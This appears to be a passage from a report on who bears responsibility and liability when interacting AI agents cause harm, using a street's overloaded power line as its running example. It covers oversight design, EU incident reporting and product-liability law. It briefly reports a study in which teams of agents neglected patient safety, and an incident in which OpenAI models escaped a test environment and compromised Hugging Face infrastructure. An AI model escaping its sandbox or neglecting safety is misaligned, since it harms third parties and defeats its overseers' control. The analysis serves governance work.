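The main proof also relies on an invalid step, from a limit on how much a member knows about the agents to the same limit on the probability of the harm. If an overload happens on 95 per cent of cold nights, a member who knows nothing about the agents' reasoning can still be 95 per cent sure of an overload on any given cold night.

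The developer who chose the policy and the approver who released it are usually outside the loop. Institutions tend to hold these people responsible, but the theorem leaves them out because it covers only harms that outsiders can't affect.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated networks and found no exceptions. They say this checks only the model's internal consistency. The test could hardly have failed, because they calculated the unassigned responsibility with the theorem's own formula. To avoid the problem the theorem describes, they suggest assigning responsibility to groups, possibly using Shapley values. The theorem is still a useful warning against demanding individual causation, individual foresight and complete allocation all at once. But it doesn't cover the street's overload, which involves no feedback between the agents.

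### Designing decisions so that several agents could have prevented the harm

Designers can also build responsibility into a system beforehand. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, count an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. By this definition, A was responsible on the overloaded night, because the line would have survived if A's homes had drawn no more than 50 kW, even with B and C at full load. B and C were not responsible, because for each of them, the other two suppliers could draw 300 kW between them and overload the line anyway.

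In their main example, three factories take turns dumping waste, each into one of two lakes. The fish in a lake die if two factories choose it. Sometimes the last factory can still save the fish and is responsible if it doesn't. But sometimes the first two have already made deaths unavoidable, though neither had a guaranteed way to prevent them, so nobody is responsible by this definition. If one company controls the second and third factories, the gap disappears, because the company can always send both factories' waste to the lake the first didn't choose. The gap remains if one company controls the first and second factories instead.

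A system has "k-oversight" if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions among agents achieves this, a division among just k agents does too. They also give a fast algorithm for finding one, which labels each decision point with the fewest separate mistakes that must still happen before harm is certain. If the starting point has a label of at least k, agent 1 takes the points labelled 1, agent 2 takes those labelled 2, and so on. The harm can then happen only if each of the k agents makes its own mistake.

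The street could have two layers of oversight if a coordinator for the suppliers drew up each night's heating plan and the operator's software had to approve it. An overload could then happen only if the coordinator drew up a bad plan and the software approved it. Running both steps in one program would remove the second layer.

These results assume that the agents take turns and know the current state, and that the effects of each action are certain. The home agents act at the same time and can't observe one another, so the design works only with an added planning step like this one. Two agents with the same flaw could also make their mistakes on the same night. The method identifies who could have prevented a harm but doesn't determine how much each of them should pay.

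### Why a named safety lead helps

An agent that could prevent a harm won't necessarily try. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one language-model agent or a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

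Teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other Claude models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a good result on one task is a poor guide to results on another.

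Remedies that didn't reliably work included a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager, but even this only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

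To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 points more sepsis cases than teams, but only 4 points more after adjusting for these three behaviours. The safety lead's advantage shrank similarly. The written specification's advantage hardly shrank, so the specification seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious.

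This is good evidence of diffused responsibility in the sepsis task, but weaker in the news task, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. All the agents ran on Claude models and worked towards a shared goal, unlike agents from competing suppliers.

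On the street, a lead at one supplier couldn't change another supplier's agents, so the lead should be a named person at the network operator, with powers over every fleet written into the suppliers' agreements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a similar principle for companies that develop general-purpose AI. They have to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

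### Reporting to the authorities

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, an article in a Polish newspaper, explains that the harm can be direct or indirect. It has to fall into one of four groups:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
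- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. It must normally do so no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if it follows up with a complete one.

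The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the incident's cause. An agent that keeps learning alters itself, so the provider should save a copy of every policy and learned value as soon as an incident starts.

The home agents are probably not high-risk, so the duty probably wouldn't apply to them. If it did, the patient's injury could count as serious harm to health. The power cut alone might not count, because an operator can reverse the disruption by replacing a fuse. B and C might also decide they had nothing to report, since the line would have failed without either of them. A shared rule should make every supplier on the line report, whatever it believes about its own part.

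Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidelines for Article 73 assume one system, one event and a simple link from cause to effect. They want the guidelines to recognise explicitly that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems, and that harm can build up over several events. One of their examples is the German petrol market, although the evidence there does not prove that the programs coordinated.

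The Act is broader than the draft they describe because it includes indirect harm. Infor's *AI popełniła poważny błąd* notes that another system may use an AI system's output and that harm may result only from a later decision. The investigator then has to reconstruct the whole chain, including what data the AI received and who acted on its output. Better guidelines would still help, because a provider that looks only at its own system may not notice that the system is part of such a chain.

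The European Commission opened a consultation on the draft in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December, so providers have no final guidance on interaction.

It is also unclear whether the duty has started. In July 2026 the European Union postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, provisions without a special date apply from 2 August 2026. However, the postponement covers Article 6, which defines high-risk systems and now doesn't apply to uses such as road traffic until December 2027. Providers may have had to report since August, or there may be no legally high-risk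 systems to report on yet.

Entries in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert support both readings. *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, while *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* mentions a grace period. The second reading fits the purpose of the delay better, but a provider that has a serious incident before December 2027 would be wise to report it anyway.

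OpenAI has already reported an incident to the EU's AI Office under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

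### Product liability in the EU

An injured patient has to seek compensation separately from any report to the authorities. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that a supplier was careless. A heating agent sold in November 2026 comes under the old directive and one sold in January 2027 under the new one. If both helped overload the same power line, different liability rules would apply to each.

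Three parts of the new directive matter most for interacting agents.

Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer generally can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software, updates or missing safety updates under the manufacturer's control. A supplier that lets its agents learn therefore remains answerable for what they learn while under its control.

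Courts must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use together with this one, including through interconnection. This is the patient's best argument that the home agents were defective. Each agent worked as designed, but a supplier could easily foresee that neighbours would have similar agents that chose the same hour. No court has yet decided whether heaters that merely share a power line are used "together" under the new directive.

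If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any one of them. The patient could recover all €90,000 from C, which could then seek contributions from A and B under national law. The choice of attribution rule would affect the suppliers but not the patient, unless the patient couldn't establish anyone's liability. B and C would still argue that the line would have failed even without them, and national courts differ in how they treat harms with more than one sufficient cause.

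The directive also gives companies a reason to keep good records. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions.

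But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The clinic couldn't claim for its lost income or the vaccines that spoiled in its fridges, because the directive excludes purely financial loss and property used only for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its contracts or on ordinary negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

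### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. In a Californian version of the case, A couldn't avoid liability by saying that its agents had chosen 1 a.m. by themselves.

The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. B could argue that the line would have failed even without its heaters, and all three suppliers could blame the network operator for not installing a breaker. In cases based on fault, California also has each defendant pay for non-economic harm, such as pain, only in proportion to its fault. A court would have to decide each defendant's share of the fault,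 and AB 316 provides no method for doing so.

### Partners that agents choose for themselves

Liability rules work best when companies know in advance which other companies' products their own will work with. The AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with the suppliers of their components and tools. But an agent that finds its own partners while running may deal with a company its provider has never heard of.

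Suppose home agents can swap heating hours. At 12:50 a.m., one of A's agents trades its 1 a.m. slot for the 2 a.m. slot of an agent it has just found. The other agent then heats at both hours and the line overloads. If that agent's owner denies the swap, nobody can prove it happened without signed messages and matching clocks. If the owner is unknown, A may be the only one to sue. The patient would then have to show that A could have foreseen the effects of a partner it didn't choose. If the partner was free open-source software published outside any commercial activity, the Product Liability Directive wouldn't apply to it.

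Personal assistants have the same problem on a larger scale. An assistant might use a booking agent, which uses a payment agent, and the user might lose money without any physical damage. The directive doesn't cover that loss, so the user has to rely on contract or consumer law. The user may have a contract only with the assistant's provider.

A deployer can close much of the gap through its own contracts. It could let its agents deal only with partners that have a verified owner, keep compatible logs and accept the same liability terms. It could also agree to answer for any partner that doesn't meet these conditions. On the street, the network operator could make these terms a condition of connecting heaters to the line, and require the suppliers to pay into a common insurance policy. The insurer would compensate the patient and the clinic before the suppliers settled their dispute over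 the six rows of the table.
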